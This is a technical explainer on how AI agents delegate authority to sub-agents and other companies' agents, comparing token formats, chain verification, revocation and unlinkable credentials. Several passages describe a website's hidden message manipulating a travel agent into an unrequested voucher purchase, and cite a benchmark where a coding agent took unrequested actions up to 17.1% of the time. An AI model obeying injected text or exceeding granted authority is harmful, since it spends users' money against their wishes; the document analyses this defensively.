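AIP refused all 600 attacks. Tests like these can catch a faulty implementation, such as one that ignores the depth limit or accepts expired tokens, but they can't show how AIP would fare against an attack its author didn't think of. Repeating an attack 100 times also adds little when the check gives the same answer each time, so the result is closer to six successes than to 600.

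The comparison's design also favours AIP. Ordinary signed tokens failed the tests for delegation depth and empty reasons because they have no fields for either. A dishonest sub-agent could pass the empty-reason test by writing any reason. Likewise, Prakash's survey finds AIP to be the only approach with all seven properties that an agent identity system needs, but he chose the properties.

The six attacks tested don't include replaying a captured token before it expires, which is the most relevant attack for a stolen credential. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't prevent this and relies on encrypted connections and nonces to do so. A more informative evaluation would include live replay, have outsiders attack the code, and compare AIP with a properly configured OAuth system. Prakash names the OAuth comparison as a next step.

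### AAuth's sub-agents

AAuth gives the sub-agent its own identity but makes it depend on its parent for authorization. The assistant's agent provider issues the sub-agent an agent token with its own key and a `parent_agent` claim that names the assistant. If the assistant is `aauth:k7q3p9n2@provider.example`, the sub-agent might be `aauth:k7q3p9n2+search1@provider.example`. According to Hardt, Mara's consent to the assistant also covers its sub-agents, so she doesn't get a prompt each time the assistant starts one.

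The sub-agent must not contact Mara's person server. If the ticket seller requires authorization for a search, the assistant gets it on the sub-agent's behalf:

1. The assistant asks the person server for a person token, which identifies Mara to the seller and works only with the sub-agent's key. It passes the token to the sub-agent.
2. The sub-agent presents the person token to the seller. The seller returns a resource token, which describes the access the sub-agent needs, and the sub-agent passes it to the assistant.
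3. The assistant sends the resource token to the person server with the sub-agent's person token and agent token. It signs this request with its own key.
4. The person server checks that the sub-agent's token names the assistant as its parent, that the resource token belongs to the sub-agent's key, and that Mara's grant to the assistant covers the request. If it doesn't, the server asks Mara.
5. The server issues an authorization token for the sub-agent's key. The assistant passes it on, and the sub-agent uses it to sign its own searches.

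Neither the assistant nor the sub-agent ever receives the other's private key. The assistant relays the tokens but can't use them, because they work only with the sub-agent's key. When the authorization token expires, the sub-agent needs the assistant's help again.

AAuth allows only one level of delegation. The person server must reject a token request signed by a sub-agent, and the agent provider must not enrol a sub-agent whose parent is a sub-agent. If the fare-search agent needed a helper for each travel site, the assistant would have to start them itself. For longer chains, Hardt expects each participant to be a full agent with its own grant.

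Hardt writes that the relationship between parent and sub-agent doesn't appear in the tokens a service receives. This is true of person and authorization tokens. But some services accept an agent token directly, and a sub-agent's agent token contains both the `parent_agent` claim and an identifier that includes the parent's. A seller that lets agents search with only an agent token would presumably receive both.

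### Choosing between them

The three methods differ in who decides what authority the sub-agent gets. With Token Exchange, the authorization server decides. With an offline token, the assistant decides. AAuth involves both the assistant and the person server in the decision.

| | Token Exchange | Macaroons and Biscuit | AAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to other parties before the first authorized search, once the sub-agent has an identity | One, to the authorization server | None, unless a caveat requires one | Three: two to the person server and one to the seller |
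| What the seller learns | The current actor and perhaps earlier ones | The restrictions and, in AIP, each agent's name and the reason for delegating | A separate key, but usually not the relationship |
| Growth with each delegation | About 80 bytes for an added actor | The text of a caveat in a macaroon, or 340 to 380 bytes in AIP | None |
| Assistant's control | It can ask for less, but the server decides | It sets the limits alone, and the sub-agent can delegate further within them | It handles every request for a new token |

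If each call takes 100 milliseconds, the sub-agent waits 0.3 seconds with AAuth and 0.1 seconds with Token Exchange before its first search. Neither delay matters for one sub-agent that makes 40 searches. The delay matters more if the assistant starts hundreds of sub-agents that each make a single request, and an offline token is clearly better for that work.

Offline tokens also avoid disclosing each sub-agent to a central server, but they may disclose more to the seller. Every service that checks an AIP token receives its mandatory reason, and Mara may not want a ticket seller to read "find a cheap train to the clinic". Other designs can disclose even more. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) lets a token list every delegation with its time, parties and scope, and acknowledges that such a list reveals relationships between users and agents. Prasad and colleagues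 offer profiles for Token Exchange that disclose the whole chain, part of it, or only the current actor. AAuth discloses the least to the seller, but it reveals to the person server where Mara's agents go.

Token size is a minor concern. Even with five delegations, an AIP token takes up less than a third of the 8 kilobytes that Prakash gives as the usual limit for HTTP headers. The nested claims in Token Exchange would need many more delegations than AIP to reach that limit.

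If the assistant controls its sub-agents' authority, a site that manipulates a sub-agent can also manipulate the assistant, a disadvantage that the table doesn't show. A search-only token prevents the sub-agent from ordering anything from the travel site, but its report to the assistant can contain the site's hidden message. If the assistant believes the message, it places the order with its own, broader authority. The message could also persuade the assistant to give the sub-agent more authority, so a component with fixed rules, like the one Bu suggested, should control what authority sub-agents receive.

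For now, the choice of method may depend on availability. Token Exchange is a finished standard, and a seller that already runs an authorization server can add it without adopting a new kind of token. Biscuit has libraries in several languages but needs sellers who accept it. AAuth is an individual draft that sellers, agent providers and person servers would all have to support. Until more sellers support one of these methods, an assistant dealing with an unfamiliar seller will probably have to make the searches itself.

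## What can go wrong when a service checks a chain of delegation?

Suppose Mara's assistant finds the right train but can't book it. It passes the booking to another company's AI travel agent, which passes the payment to a payment agent at a third company. The payment agent sends the ticket seller an order for 118 euros, along with a delegation chain of three links: Mara to the assistant, the assistant to the travel agent, and the travel agent to the payment agent. Whatever format the links take, the seller has to decide whether they connect the order to Mara.

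### What each link has to show

For every link, the seller needs to establish four things:

1. The parent agreed to the delegation.
2. The child holds the key that the link names. The payment agent shows this by signing the order, and the agents before it by signing the next link.
3. The grant was live when the child used it, meaning that it hadn't expired and nobody had revoked it.
4. The link belongs to the same task as its neighbours.

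Nagabhushanaradhya's OIDC-A lists every delegation in the token and requires a service to confirm that the steps are in chronological order, that it trusts the issuer of each one, that the recipient of each step is the delegator of the next, and that no step's scope exceeds the delegator's. The service must also enforce any constraints, apply its own policy, and check any signatures on individual steps.

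These rules leave gaps in all four requirements. Because signatures on individual steps are optional, the seller may have to rely on the issuer's claim that a parent agreed. A step can also omit the child's key, an expiry time, and the identifier that would help someone revoke it. Only an optional description of its purpose ties a step to a task.

### A link from another chain

A chain can pass OIDC-A's checks on order, parties and scope even when its links come from different tasks. For example, Mara lets her assistant buy a train ticket at nine o'clock and concert tickets at ten. Five minutes later, the assistant passes the concert job to a tour company's agent. If the nine o'clock grant is joined to the tour agent's link, the chain passes although nobody asked the tour agent to buy a train ticket. The times are in order, the assistant is both the recipient in the first link and the delegator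 in the second, and both scopes are `orders:write`.

An attacker can't simply assemble this chain, because the authorization server signs the token that contains it. But if the server itself joins the wrong steps, the seller may have no way to notice. Including a hash of the previous link in each link solves this problem, because the tour agent's link then fits only the ten o'clock grant.

In AAuth, the person server checks that a service passing on a token was the token's intended recipient. When the travel agent needs a token for the payment agent, it sends the person server the token that the assistant presented to it, as evidence of whom it is acting for. That token names the travel agent's domain as its audience. The travel agent identifies itself with an agent token, and the person server checks that the same domain issued it. Another agent that obtained the assistant's token would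 fail this check. The check works only if the travel agent's company is its own agent provider, which Hardt requires of every service that calls others in this way.

### A missing link

Suppose the seller has blocked the travel agent, and somebody deletes that agent's link so that the chain runs straight from the assistant to the payment agent. Any restriction in the deleted link, such as "refundable fares only", is lost too.

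*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares several ways of recording a chain. If each company signs only its own agent's record, a deleted record goes unnoticed because the remaining signatures are still valid. If each record also contains a signed hash of its parent's record, deleting a record from the middle of the chain leaves the next one with a hash that doesn't match the record before it. Deleting records from the beginning doesn't cause a mismatch among the rest, so each record also states its depth in the chain. A verifier that receives two records, the last with a depth of three, can detect that one is missing.

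### A stolen key and a false parent

The hash in a child record identifies the parent record, but it doesn't prove that the parent's company approved the delegation. Suppose a thief steals the signing key of the payment agent's company and has seen one of the travel agent's records. The thief writes a new payment record containing the hash of the travel agent's record and signs it with the stolen key. Because the hash is correct and the signature is valid, the seller accepts a delegation that the travel agent's company never made.

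Liu and Yu prevent this by requiring both companies to sign the link. Each signs the same text,

$$\tau = label \,\|\, H(parent) \,\|\, child,$$

where $H(parent)$ is a hash of the parent's record and $child$ is the child's full record, apart from the signatures on the link. The label stops anyone from reusing the signature in another protocol. The thief can produce the payment company's signature on $\tau$ but not the travel company's. Liu and Yu prove that the thief's chance of success is negligible as long as the signature scheme and the hash function are secure. With the child's signature alone, the thief always succeeds.

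This weakness arises when the child writes the record and only refers to the parent in it. Biscuit tokens avoid it because the parent adds the block that names the child, which shows the parent's consent.

The scheme fails if a thief has the keys of both companies. Links between agents of the same company require only one signature, so a thief with that company's key can rewrite all of those links. The seller needs a list of trusted companies, with some control over who joins it, because otherwise a thief could register as a parent. Liu and Yu say that their protocol doesn't protect an open ecosystem where anyone can register, so it suits the link between the travel and payment companies better than an assistant on a private laptop.

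The software accepted none of the 27,000 altered chains it was tested with. This result is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that the code follows its rules for the attacks chosen for the test.

### What the second signature costs

Liu and Yu report that checking the chain took 24.3 microseconds with signed hashes and 499.2 microseconds with two signatures per link. Their abstract gives these as times per link, but their results section gives them as times for a chain of depth five. Even if the times are per link, checking five links with two signatures each would take about 2.5 milliseconds.

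They also ran a complete workflow on one computer. A parent process called a child agent over A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. The child fetched information from an MCP tool, and a local language model wrote the answer. Each version ran 30 tasks:

| Evidence | Average time per task | Size of evidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 770.8 ms | None |
| Child's signature and a hash of the parent | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes |
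| Both signatures | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes |

The version with two signatures does more work than the version with one but ran faster, so 30 tasks were too few to distinguish the added time from ordinary variation. Measured directly, issuing the child's evidence with two signatures took 11.6 milliseconds and checking everything took 16.7, while the model took 681.3 milliseconds to write its answer. On three Amazon cloud machines in separate zones, issuing took about 3.7 milliseconds and checking about 5.0, excluding the time for encrypted connections or a key management service.

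Availability is probably the larger problem. The parent's company has to be online to sign when the delegation happens, and if it refuses or doesn't answer in time, the delegation fails.

### A valid chain for the wrong purchase

Even if all the keys are safe and every link is genuine, the travel agent may read the hidden message about gift vouchers and ask the payment agent to buy one for 100 euros. If the links allow any order up to 120 euros, this one passes every check. The travel agent is a confused deputy, and the chain correctly shows that its authority came from Mara.

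*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes four defects that recur across 39 papers. One is that a mechanism checks whether an action is permitted, but not whether anyone wants it now. An agent can take unwanted actions even without an attacker. In one benchmark that Rashidi surveys, the rate at which the coding agent Claude Code took unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the prompt no longer stated what the agent was authorized to do.

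A chain can still help an investigator afterwards. In Liu and Yu's design, each record contains a hash of the agent's output. The company's software computes the hash when it releases the output, and the model never handles the signing key. If the travel company later claims that it asked for a train ticket, the payment company can produce the message it received and show that its hash matches the one in the travel company's signed record. The companies have to keep the messages, because nobody can recover a message from its hash. The record also depends on the company's software reporting the output accurately, and a manipulated agent's request for a voucher will be recorded like any other request.

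### Does one unverifiable agent spoil the chain?

Rashidi also cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a delegation chain undermines verification of every agent after it. As stated, this seems to mean that the seller would have to reject the payment agent's signature because of a problem with the travel agent.

The result, from Ziling Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, is about something else. Zhou wants to verify that an agent really used the model it claims to use. A verifier does this by giving the declared model the recorded input again and comparing the new output with the original. The argument for chains has four steps:

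1. The travel agent's output can't be reproduced, so nobody can tell whether its declared model produced it.
2. The payment agent receives that output as its input.
3. Running the payment agent's model again can show that it processed the input faithfully, but not that the input was legitimate.
4. The same applies to every agent that builds on the payment agent's output.

The argument is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definition of an unverifiable agent and doesn't involve keys, consent or expiry. The seller can still check all three links in Mara's chain, whatever model the travel agent runs, and a verifier can still test the payment agent by itself.

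The argument also assumes that each agent's input comes only from the agent before it. In AP2, the seller signs the checkout, so the payment agent can get the item and price from the seller, without relying on the travel agent, and compare them with Mara's signed conditions. Zhou allows for other ways to restore verification after a weak link, such as a human check, secure hardware or a second run.

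A chain in which every agent passes this test may still be unsafe. If the travel agent's input includes the page with the hidden message, running the model again will probably produce the same request for a voucher, and the test will confirm it. The test also gives only statistical assurance. If a model passes $n$ independent checks, Zhou's bound gives 99% confidence that its output would fail the comparison on at most

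$$\epsilon = 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

of similar prompts. With 50 checks, that is about 9%. For three such agents in a row, the bounds add up to about a quarter of tasks in which at least one could differ undetected.

Some models can hardly be tested this way because their outputs vary too much. In Zhou's tests, repeated outputs from Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 for similarity, where 1 means identical text, while those from Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Zhou recommends using reproducible models in the middle of a chain and the others only at the end.

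### Must authority shrink at every link?

Nagabhushanaradhya says yes. If $A_i$ is the authority at step $i$, every step in OIDC-A must satisfy

$$A_{i+1} \subseteq A_i.$$

The seller can check this mechanically, and a manipulated agent can't give a sub-agent powers it doesn't have itself. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens enforce the same rule through their construction.

Hardt rejects the strict subset rule for calls between services. In his example, a flight-booking service has to ask a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the user nor the user's agent could do directly. Under the rule, Mara's assistant would need permission to charge cards at the processor just to pass that permission on. This would make the assistant more dangerous, because anyone who manipulated it could try to use the permission too.

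The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of authority. The right to spend up to 120 euros on a ticket comes from Mara, and no agent in the chain should be able to increase it. The right to submit card charges comes from the travel company's contract with the processor, so Mara has no authority to reduce it. OIDC-A's comparison of scopes can't distinguish between these rights, because it treats `payments:charge` only as a permission that the previous step lacked.

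Hardt's alternative has a drawback too. In AAuth, the person server evaluates each call against the user's mission and intent, and the service that receives the call applies its own policy, but no fixed rule guarantees that the later authority fits within the earlier one. If Mara's mission is one vague sentence, the person server has little basis for evaluating her agent's calls. Hardt does keep a limit when an agent passes part of its own job to a sub-agent, because AAuth then compares the request with the parent's grant.

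It seems best to let technical permissions change from link to link but never loosen the user's limits. Every service in the chain then has to interpret "one ticket, 120 euros" as a limit on how Mara's money is spent, whatever it calls its own permissions.

### Should the seller see every link?

OIDC-A and the OAuth draft by Prasad and colleagues can both put the whole chain in the token. AAuth has no chain claim. Instead, when its person server issues a token based on an earlier one, it stores the earlier token's issuer and identifier so it can trace the chain later. Even an access server, which applies a service's policy in AAuth, doesn't record any of the chain.

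A seller that sees every link can refuse an order that passed through a company it distrusts. If there's a dispute, it has its own evidence and can tell who was involved without the person server's cooperation. But the seller also learns which agents and companies Mara uses, and it has to recognize all of their keys before it can rely on the signatures.

Seeing the chain is also less valuable if the seller can't verify it. If the steps aren't signed, the seller still has to trust the server that compiled the list, as it would in AAuth. Mara then gives up some privacy for little extra security. OAuth Token Exchange keeps earlier actors out of the access decision, so the extra links there would serve only as a log.

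For a 118-euro ticket, a signed statement from a server the seller trusts is probably enough, with the full record kept for disputes. A bank releasing a large payment has more reason to demand every link in the chain, signed by both sides, because it may have to prove what happened without relying on any one company's records.

### Withdrawing authority from a chain

If Mara changes her mind about the trip, the assistant may stop at once while the other two agents continue. The simplest protection is to give their tokens short lifetimes, but a chain of delegation can extend the time before the last token expires. Suppose each token lasts an hour, and each agent can get one for the next agent just before its own expires. The travel agent's token could then last until almost two hours after the start, and the payment agent's until almost three. To prevent this, an issuer can make each agent's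 token expire no later than that of the agent before it in the chain.

Cascading revocation is faster. In AAuth, Mara's person server notifies the service that a token is no longer valid, and the person server should also revoke any later tokens it issued on the basis of that one. Hardt allows for services that don't accept these messages or don't respond. Such services continue to honour the token until it expires, which can take an hour, or a day for an agent token that the agent presents directly. Services don't check with the issuer when they verify a token, so they have no other way to learn that it has been revoked.

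Cascades become harder when an agent has several parents. Suppose Mara also uses a calendar agent, and both it and her assistant have authorized the same travel agent to book her trips. If she withdraws only the assistant's delegation, a cascade that revokes everything below it would cut off the travel and payment agents, although the calendar agent still authorizes them. A cascade can also revoke too little. If the assistant's delegation were the only one, a cascade limited to the travel company's records would stop the travel agent but miss the payment agent at the other company.

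Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority. Let $G$ be the graph of all delegations, $e$ the one that Mara withdraws, and $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ the agents that some unbroken path connects to a trusted starting point, here Mara. The agents to revoke are

$$T = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

that is, those that had a path before she removed the link and have none afterwards.

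A service can miss agents it should revoke when several delegations are withdrawn at once. If Mara withdraws the assistant's and the calendar agent's delegations together, a program that checks each withdrawal separately finds that the travel agent still has another parent in both cases, so it does not revoke it. The program has to remove both links before it looks for surviving paths. In tests on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

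They also recorded workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and compared five methods on 1,960 withdrawals:

| Method | Exactly right | Main drawback |
|---|---:|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | Agents' companies have to sign and publish extra records |
| Rechecking the complete graph | 100% | The service needs the whole graph |
| Revoking everything below the link | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another parent |
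| Revoking all of the agent's authority, whoever granted it | Not reported | Cut off the shared agent in the same 320 cases |
| Revoking within one company | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed a company boundary |

VERA was bound to score perfectly because its rule defines the right answer. The other rows are more informative, but they don't show how often these errors occur in practice, because they come from 25 combinations of workflow and input that the researchers set up and ran 20 times each.

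A service can check VERA's answer without the whole graph. Each company signs a complete list of the delegations its agent has accepted, so nobody can make an agent look cut off by hiding a surviving parent. For graphs of 200 to 2,000 agents, the evidence needed for this check was about two thirds the size of the full graph. However, VERA doesn't deliver the revocation messages. Its rule also assumes that one surviving parent is enough, which doesn't suit a payment that needs approval from both Mara and her partner, because losing either approval should stop it.

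The travel agent may also have unfinished work from the parent it lost. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires an agent with another valid path to switch to that path in one atomic step before continuing. The system then has to account for requests the agent sent under the old authority, because they can still take effect.

Suppose Mara withdrew her permission after the payment agent sent the order but before it got a reply. Revocation blocks a retry, but it doesn't cancel the original order or show whether it succeeded, so the money has to stay reserved until the seller reports the outcome. If the sale went through, Mara has to ask the seller for a refund. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents also make duplicates harder to recognize. Ordinary software repeats a failed request unchanged, but an agent may split it in two or try a different tool, so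 the new attempt may not carry the old order's number.

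## Can a service recognise an agent without tracking its user?

Suppose Mara's assistant reorders a medicine from an online pharmacy and then buys her a train ticket. If both shops receive the same public key, they can combine their records, and the ticket seller can learn which medicine she takes. They could also link the purchases through an agent identifier that is the same everywhere, or through attestation evidence that contains a device's permanent key. Only one of the shops needs to know Mara's name for both to identify her.

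Companies have used cookies to track people for years, but an agent's requests can reveal more than a person's clicks. Flanagan argues that they may show a person's goals, constraints, and which decisions they are willing to delegate. She contrasts a person who visited several airline sites with one who told an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No party to the booking needs all of that information. Structured grants make the problem worse because they present details such as a spending limit or travel date as labelled fields that a database can store and match.

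### Three parties that could link requests

The ticket seller can link Mara's visits to one another. It often has a good reason to, such as blocking a faulty copy of the assistant, and she expects it if she has an account there. Two services can link her visits across both by comparing records, which she probably doesn't expect. The issuer of her credential can also link her to a visit by comparing what it issued with what the service received. This is the hardest linking to prevent, because the issuer knows who she is and made the credential.

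A credential can't hide what the rest of the request reveals. A ticket order contains Mara's name and perhaps her card number, and every request comes from a network address. Text can identify people too. The IETF's (2026) minutes of a July privacy session list a talk on large-scale de-anonymization with language models. Unlinkable credentials are therefore most useful for requests that don't need a name, such as the assistant's 40 fare searches.

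### Pairwise identifiers in AAuth

AAuth recommends that Mara's person server give each service a pairwise `sub` value for her, meaning one that differs at each service. She might be `p7x2` to the ticket seller and `m4kd` to the pharmacy. An agent token gives her much less privacy because, as Hardt points out, its agent identifier is the same at every service and each agent belongs to exactly one person. The identifier therefore amounts to a global pseudonym for that person.

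The pairwise `sub` helps less than it seems to, because the token that contains it also contains the assistant's public key. Hardt's draft acknowledges that the agent signs with one key everywhere, and that services able to compare key fingerprints can link its requests regardless of `sub`. Replacing the key every hour, as his guidance suggests, might appear to limit the damage to an hour. It doesn't, because the pairwise identifiers outlast the key:

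1. At 12:10, the pharmacy records an order from `m4kd` with the fingerprint of the current key.
2. At 12:40, the ticket seller records an order from `p7x2` with the same fingerprint.
3. The shops compare records, find the fingerprint in both, and conclude that `m4kd` and `p7x2` are one person.
4. They join everything that either has recorded under those two names, including orders from last year and next year.

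Other values in the tokens can have the same effect. When an agent works under an approved mission, AAuth puts a hash of the mission in its person and authorization tokens. If one mission covers a train ticket and a hotel room, both sellers receive the same hash. The hash keeps the mission's text from services, as the draft's privacy section describes, but it is still a shared value.

Each token also identifies the person server that issued it. If Mara ran a person server only for herself, its address would identify her everywhere, no matter how often `sub` changed. Using a large provider with a million customers would hide her better, but the provider would see where all of them shop.

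### A separate key for each service

The assistant could avoid the shared fingerprint by generating one key for the ticket seller and another for the pharmacy. Passkeys already use a new key pair for every website, and DPoP lets an agent use a different key with each authorization server. In AAuth, the assistant would need a separate agent token for each key, so with 20 services and one-hour tokens it might renew 20 tokens an hour instead of one. Separate keys wouldn't help at services that read the agent token directly, because the agent identifier in it would stay the same.

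Using a separate key for each service still lets each service link Mara's visits. The assistant can prevent that too by using each key only once. An issuer might supply a batch of 50 credentials, each with its own key and signature, and the assistant would use 41 of them for its searches and the order. Neither shop would see the same key or signature twice. But the issuer signed all 50 credentials for Mara, so it could recognize any of them if a shop sent it a copy.

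### Showing part of a credential

Suppose the seller offers a discount to people under 26, and Mara has a signed credential that states her name, address and birth date and confirms that she is under 26. Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens, or SD-JWT, lets the assistant reveal only the last of these. For each claim, the issuer picks a random value called a salt, computes

$$h_i = H(salt_i, name_i, value_i),$$

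and signs the list of hashes. The assistant sends the signed list, along with the salt, name and value of the one claim it wants to show. The seller hashes these and looks for the result in the list. The salts stop the seller from guessing the hidden claims. Without them, it could hash every birth date in the past century, only about 36,500 of them, and see which one matched.

SD-JWT hides the other claims but doesn't stop services from linking Mara's visits. The signed list is identical each time the assistant sends it, so services can recognise her by the issuer's signature. If the credential names a key for proof of possession, that repeats as well. The usual remedy is to issue a batch of copies with different salts, keys and signatures, but as with any batch, the issuer can still link the copies to each other.

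BBS signatures remove the repetition. The issuer signs all the claims together, but the assistant never shows anyone the signature. It instead sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature on a set of claims that includes "under 26". The proof reveals nothing else. Each proof contains fresh random values, so two proofs from the same credential look unrelated, even to the issuer. A proof can also include the seller's nonce to prevent replay.

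This protects privacy well, but the seller can't tell forty searches by one assistant from one search each by forty assistants. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) reject the older Camenisch-Lysyanskaya credentials for a similar reason. These credentials don't prevent repeated use at one server, so the server can't limit the rate of requests. They reject BBS+, a close relative of BBS, because it relies on an elliptic-curve operation called a pairing and has no obvious replacement that would withstand quantum computers. If the assistant reveals claims as specific as Mara's exact birth date and postcode, the seller can also use them to link her requests, despite the randomness in the proof.

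### A blind signature in small numbers

A blind signature lets an issuer sign a message without seeing it. In this example, the issuer's public RSA key consists of $N = 33$ and $e = 3$, and its private key is $d = 7$. All results are remainders after division by 33. The assistant needs a signature on the message 5, which stands for a serial number it picked at random.

1. The assistant picks a blinding factor, 2, and computes $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which leaves 7. It sends 7 to the issuer.
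2. The issuer signs by computing $7^7$, which leaves 28, and returns 28.
3. The assistant divides by its blinding factor and gets 14.
4. The assistant shows the seller 5 and 14. The seller computes $14^3 = 2744$, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The division in step 3 works because signing turns the cubed blinding factor back into the factor itself. For a message $m$ and a factor $r$,

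$$(m \cdot r^e)^d = m^d \cdot r \pmod N.$$

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the seller saw 5 and 14. They can't link the two pairs by sharing what they saw. If the assistant had started with the message 8 and the blinding factor 14, it would also have sent 7, and it would have turned the issuer's reply of 28 into 2, a valid signature on 8. So the issuer can't tell from the 7 whether it signed 5 or 8. Patton (2026) notes in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that this holds against any amount of computing power. A quantum computer could forge new signatures, but it couldn't work out who received an old one.

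These numbers are far too small to be secure, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and calculate the private key. Real systems use an $N$ of at least 2,048 bits, and they hash and pad the message before blinding it.

### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass, an IETF protocol, uses blind signatures to issue anonymous tokens. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how it could work for AI agents. Mara logs in to the platform behind her assistant. The platform acts as the attester, which means it vouches for her and limits how many tokens she gets, perhaps to 100 an hour. The assistant generates random 32-byte serial numbers, and an issuer signs them without seeing them. When the assistant visits a website, it sends one serial number with its signature. If the signature is valid and the site hasn't seen the number before, it lets the request through.

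This lets the site slow one agent's excessive requests without blocking everyone on the same platform. Today, according to Cloudflare, the best response to an attack is often to block its source, and if the source is an AI platform, that can shut out all its honest users.

### Remembering a token without recognizing its owner

Single-use serial numbers let the seller stop replay without making Mara's requests linkable. The seller remembers the number in each request so that it notices a repeat. Mara's requests are unlinkable only if nothing in one appears in another, and an honest agent never sends the same number twice. The seller can therefore link only a token and its replay.

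The seller needs more memory for this. It can delete a DPoP proof after a minute or so because the proof has a timestamp. A basic blind signature covers only a message that the issuer can't see, so the issuer can't add an expiry time, and the token stays valid for as long as the issuer's key does. With 500 requests a second and a new key every day, the seller would have to store 43.2 million serial numbers, or about 1.4 gigabytes. Changing the key more often would shorten the list, but fewer people would then share each key, so a token signed during a quiet hour might belong to one of only a few people.

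A serial number also doesn't identify an agent instance. If the faulty copy on Mara's laptop books and cancels the same seat forty times, each request arrives with a different token, and the seller can't tell that they share a source. The seller also can't tell who obtained a token. Mara could lend some to a friend, and malware could copy the unused ones from her laptop. A basic token is a bearer credential until somebody spends it. This makes it less secure than a signing key, but only slightly, because a thief can use each token only once and can't use the spent tokens in the seller's logs.

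The table compares what each method prevents, assuming that nothing else in the request identifies Mara.

| What the assistant shows | Can one service link visits? | Can two services link her? | Can the issuer link her, with a service's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent identifier everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pairwise identifier with a shared key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pairwise identifier and a key per service | Yes | No | Yes |
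| One SD-JWT, shown repeatedly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A batch of single-use credentials | No | No | Yes |
| BBS proofs | No | No | No |
| Blind-signed tokens | No | No | No |

A seller that wants to recognize the assistant, without letting anyone else do so, would need "yes, no, no", which is missing from the table. A zero-knowledge proof can provide it. Suppose Mara's credential contains a secret $k$ that even the issuer doesn't know. For each site, the assistant computes

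$$p = F(k, site),$$

where $F$ is a function whose results look random to anyone without $k$. It sends $p$ with a proof that $p$ comes from the secret in a valid credential. The ticket seller sees the same $p$ every time, and the pharmacy sees an unrelated value.

Rescorla and Barnes use a value of this kind, which they call a nullifier, but they also include the current time window so that an agent can claim only one allowance per site in each period. Without the time window, the seller would have a lasting pseudonym that it could block. The block would hold only if the issuer limited the number of credentials per person, because a new credential means a new $k$.

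### Many requests from one credential

Blind signatures require a lot of traffic when an assistant needs many tokens. Each token takes about half a kilobyte to issue, so 1,000 tokens take about 500 kilobytes. The assistant also can't safely use one token at two sites, because the sites could compare serial numbers. A Privacy Pass draft on batched issuance, in the IETF's *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts*, lets clients request several tokens in one exchange, but they still need a separate token for each request to a site.

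*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential, called ARC, that an agent can present a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the presentations to each other or to the credential's issuance. The agent can send the presentations in parallel and can choose the site after receiving the credential.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. The assistant proves it has enough credit and reveals a single-use serial number. The server deducts the credits spent without seeing the balance and returns a new token for the remainder. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) states that the issuer can't link these transactions to one another or to the original grant of credits.

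Cloudflare measured the cost of both designs, along with blind RSA signatures and VOPRF, a cheaper kind of token that only the holder of the issuer's secret key can check. For 1,000 requests, its figures work out as follows:

| | Blind RSA | VOPRF | ARC | ACT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Server time to issue | 2,690 ms | 99 ms | 1.3 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Traffic to issue | 512 KB | 64 KB | 0.7 KB | 0.3 KB |
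| Server time to check | 37 ms | 57 ms | 740 ms | 1,785 ms |
| Total server time | 2,727 ms | 156 ms | 741 ms | 1,785 ms |
| Size of each request's proof | 300 bytes | 96 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |

Cloudflare concludes that issuing and checking single-use tokens currently takes a server less computation than checking the newer credentials. Its measurements show this for VOPRF but not for blind RSA, where slow issuing makes the total time longer than for either newer design. In every case, the server takes less than 3 milliseconds per request.

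However, the IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC on 22 July because it couldn't develop an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). Patton had explained the weakness in May. Each ARC presentation includes a tag computed from the credential's secret $k$ and a counter $n$, and a quantum computer could recover $k + n$ from the tag. Two tags from one credential would then give sums that differ by less than the presentation limit, which would almost never happen with tags from different credentials. A site could therefore store tags now and link them years later.

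Patton also presented a fix, which he credits to Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù. It computes the tags from a random polynomial, which hides the credential perfectly up to the limit, but the computation grows in proportion to that limit. He considers it unsuitable for high limits and says it still needs a full security analysis.

ACT doesn't have ARC's weakness, because a quantum attacker could forge ACT tokens but couldn't link past payments. ACT also allows a kind of blocking, since a server that suspects an attack can keep the payment and return no new token, without learning whom it has blocked. Cloudflare suggests deducting more credits for suspicious requests, so that an agent that repeatedly misbehaves runs out sooner. That would work reasonably well against the copy that keeps booking and cancelling a seat.

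However, an agent has to wait for its new token before it can send the next request. That suits a sub-agent making 40 searches in a row, but 40 sub-agents searching in parallel would need 40 tokens. If the seller's reply gets lost, the assistant loses its remaining credit unless the seller can safely send the same reply again. The issuer and the site that checks the token also have to share a secret key, so a ticket seller would need to issue its own tokens or rely on a company such as Cloudflare that sits in front of its website.

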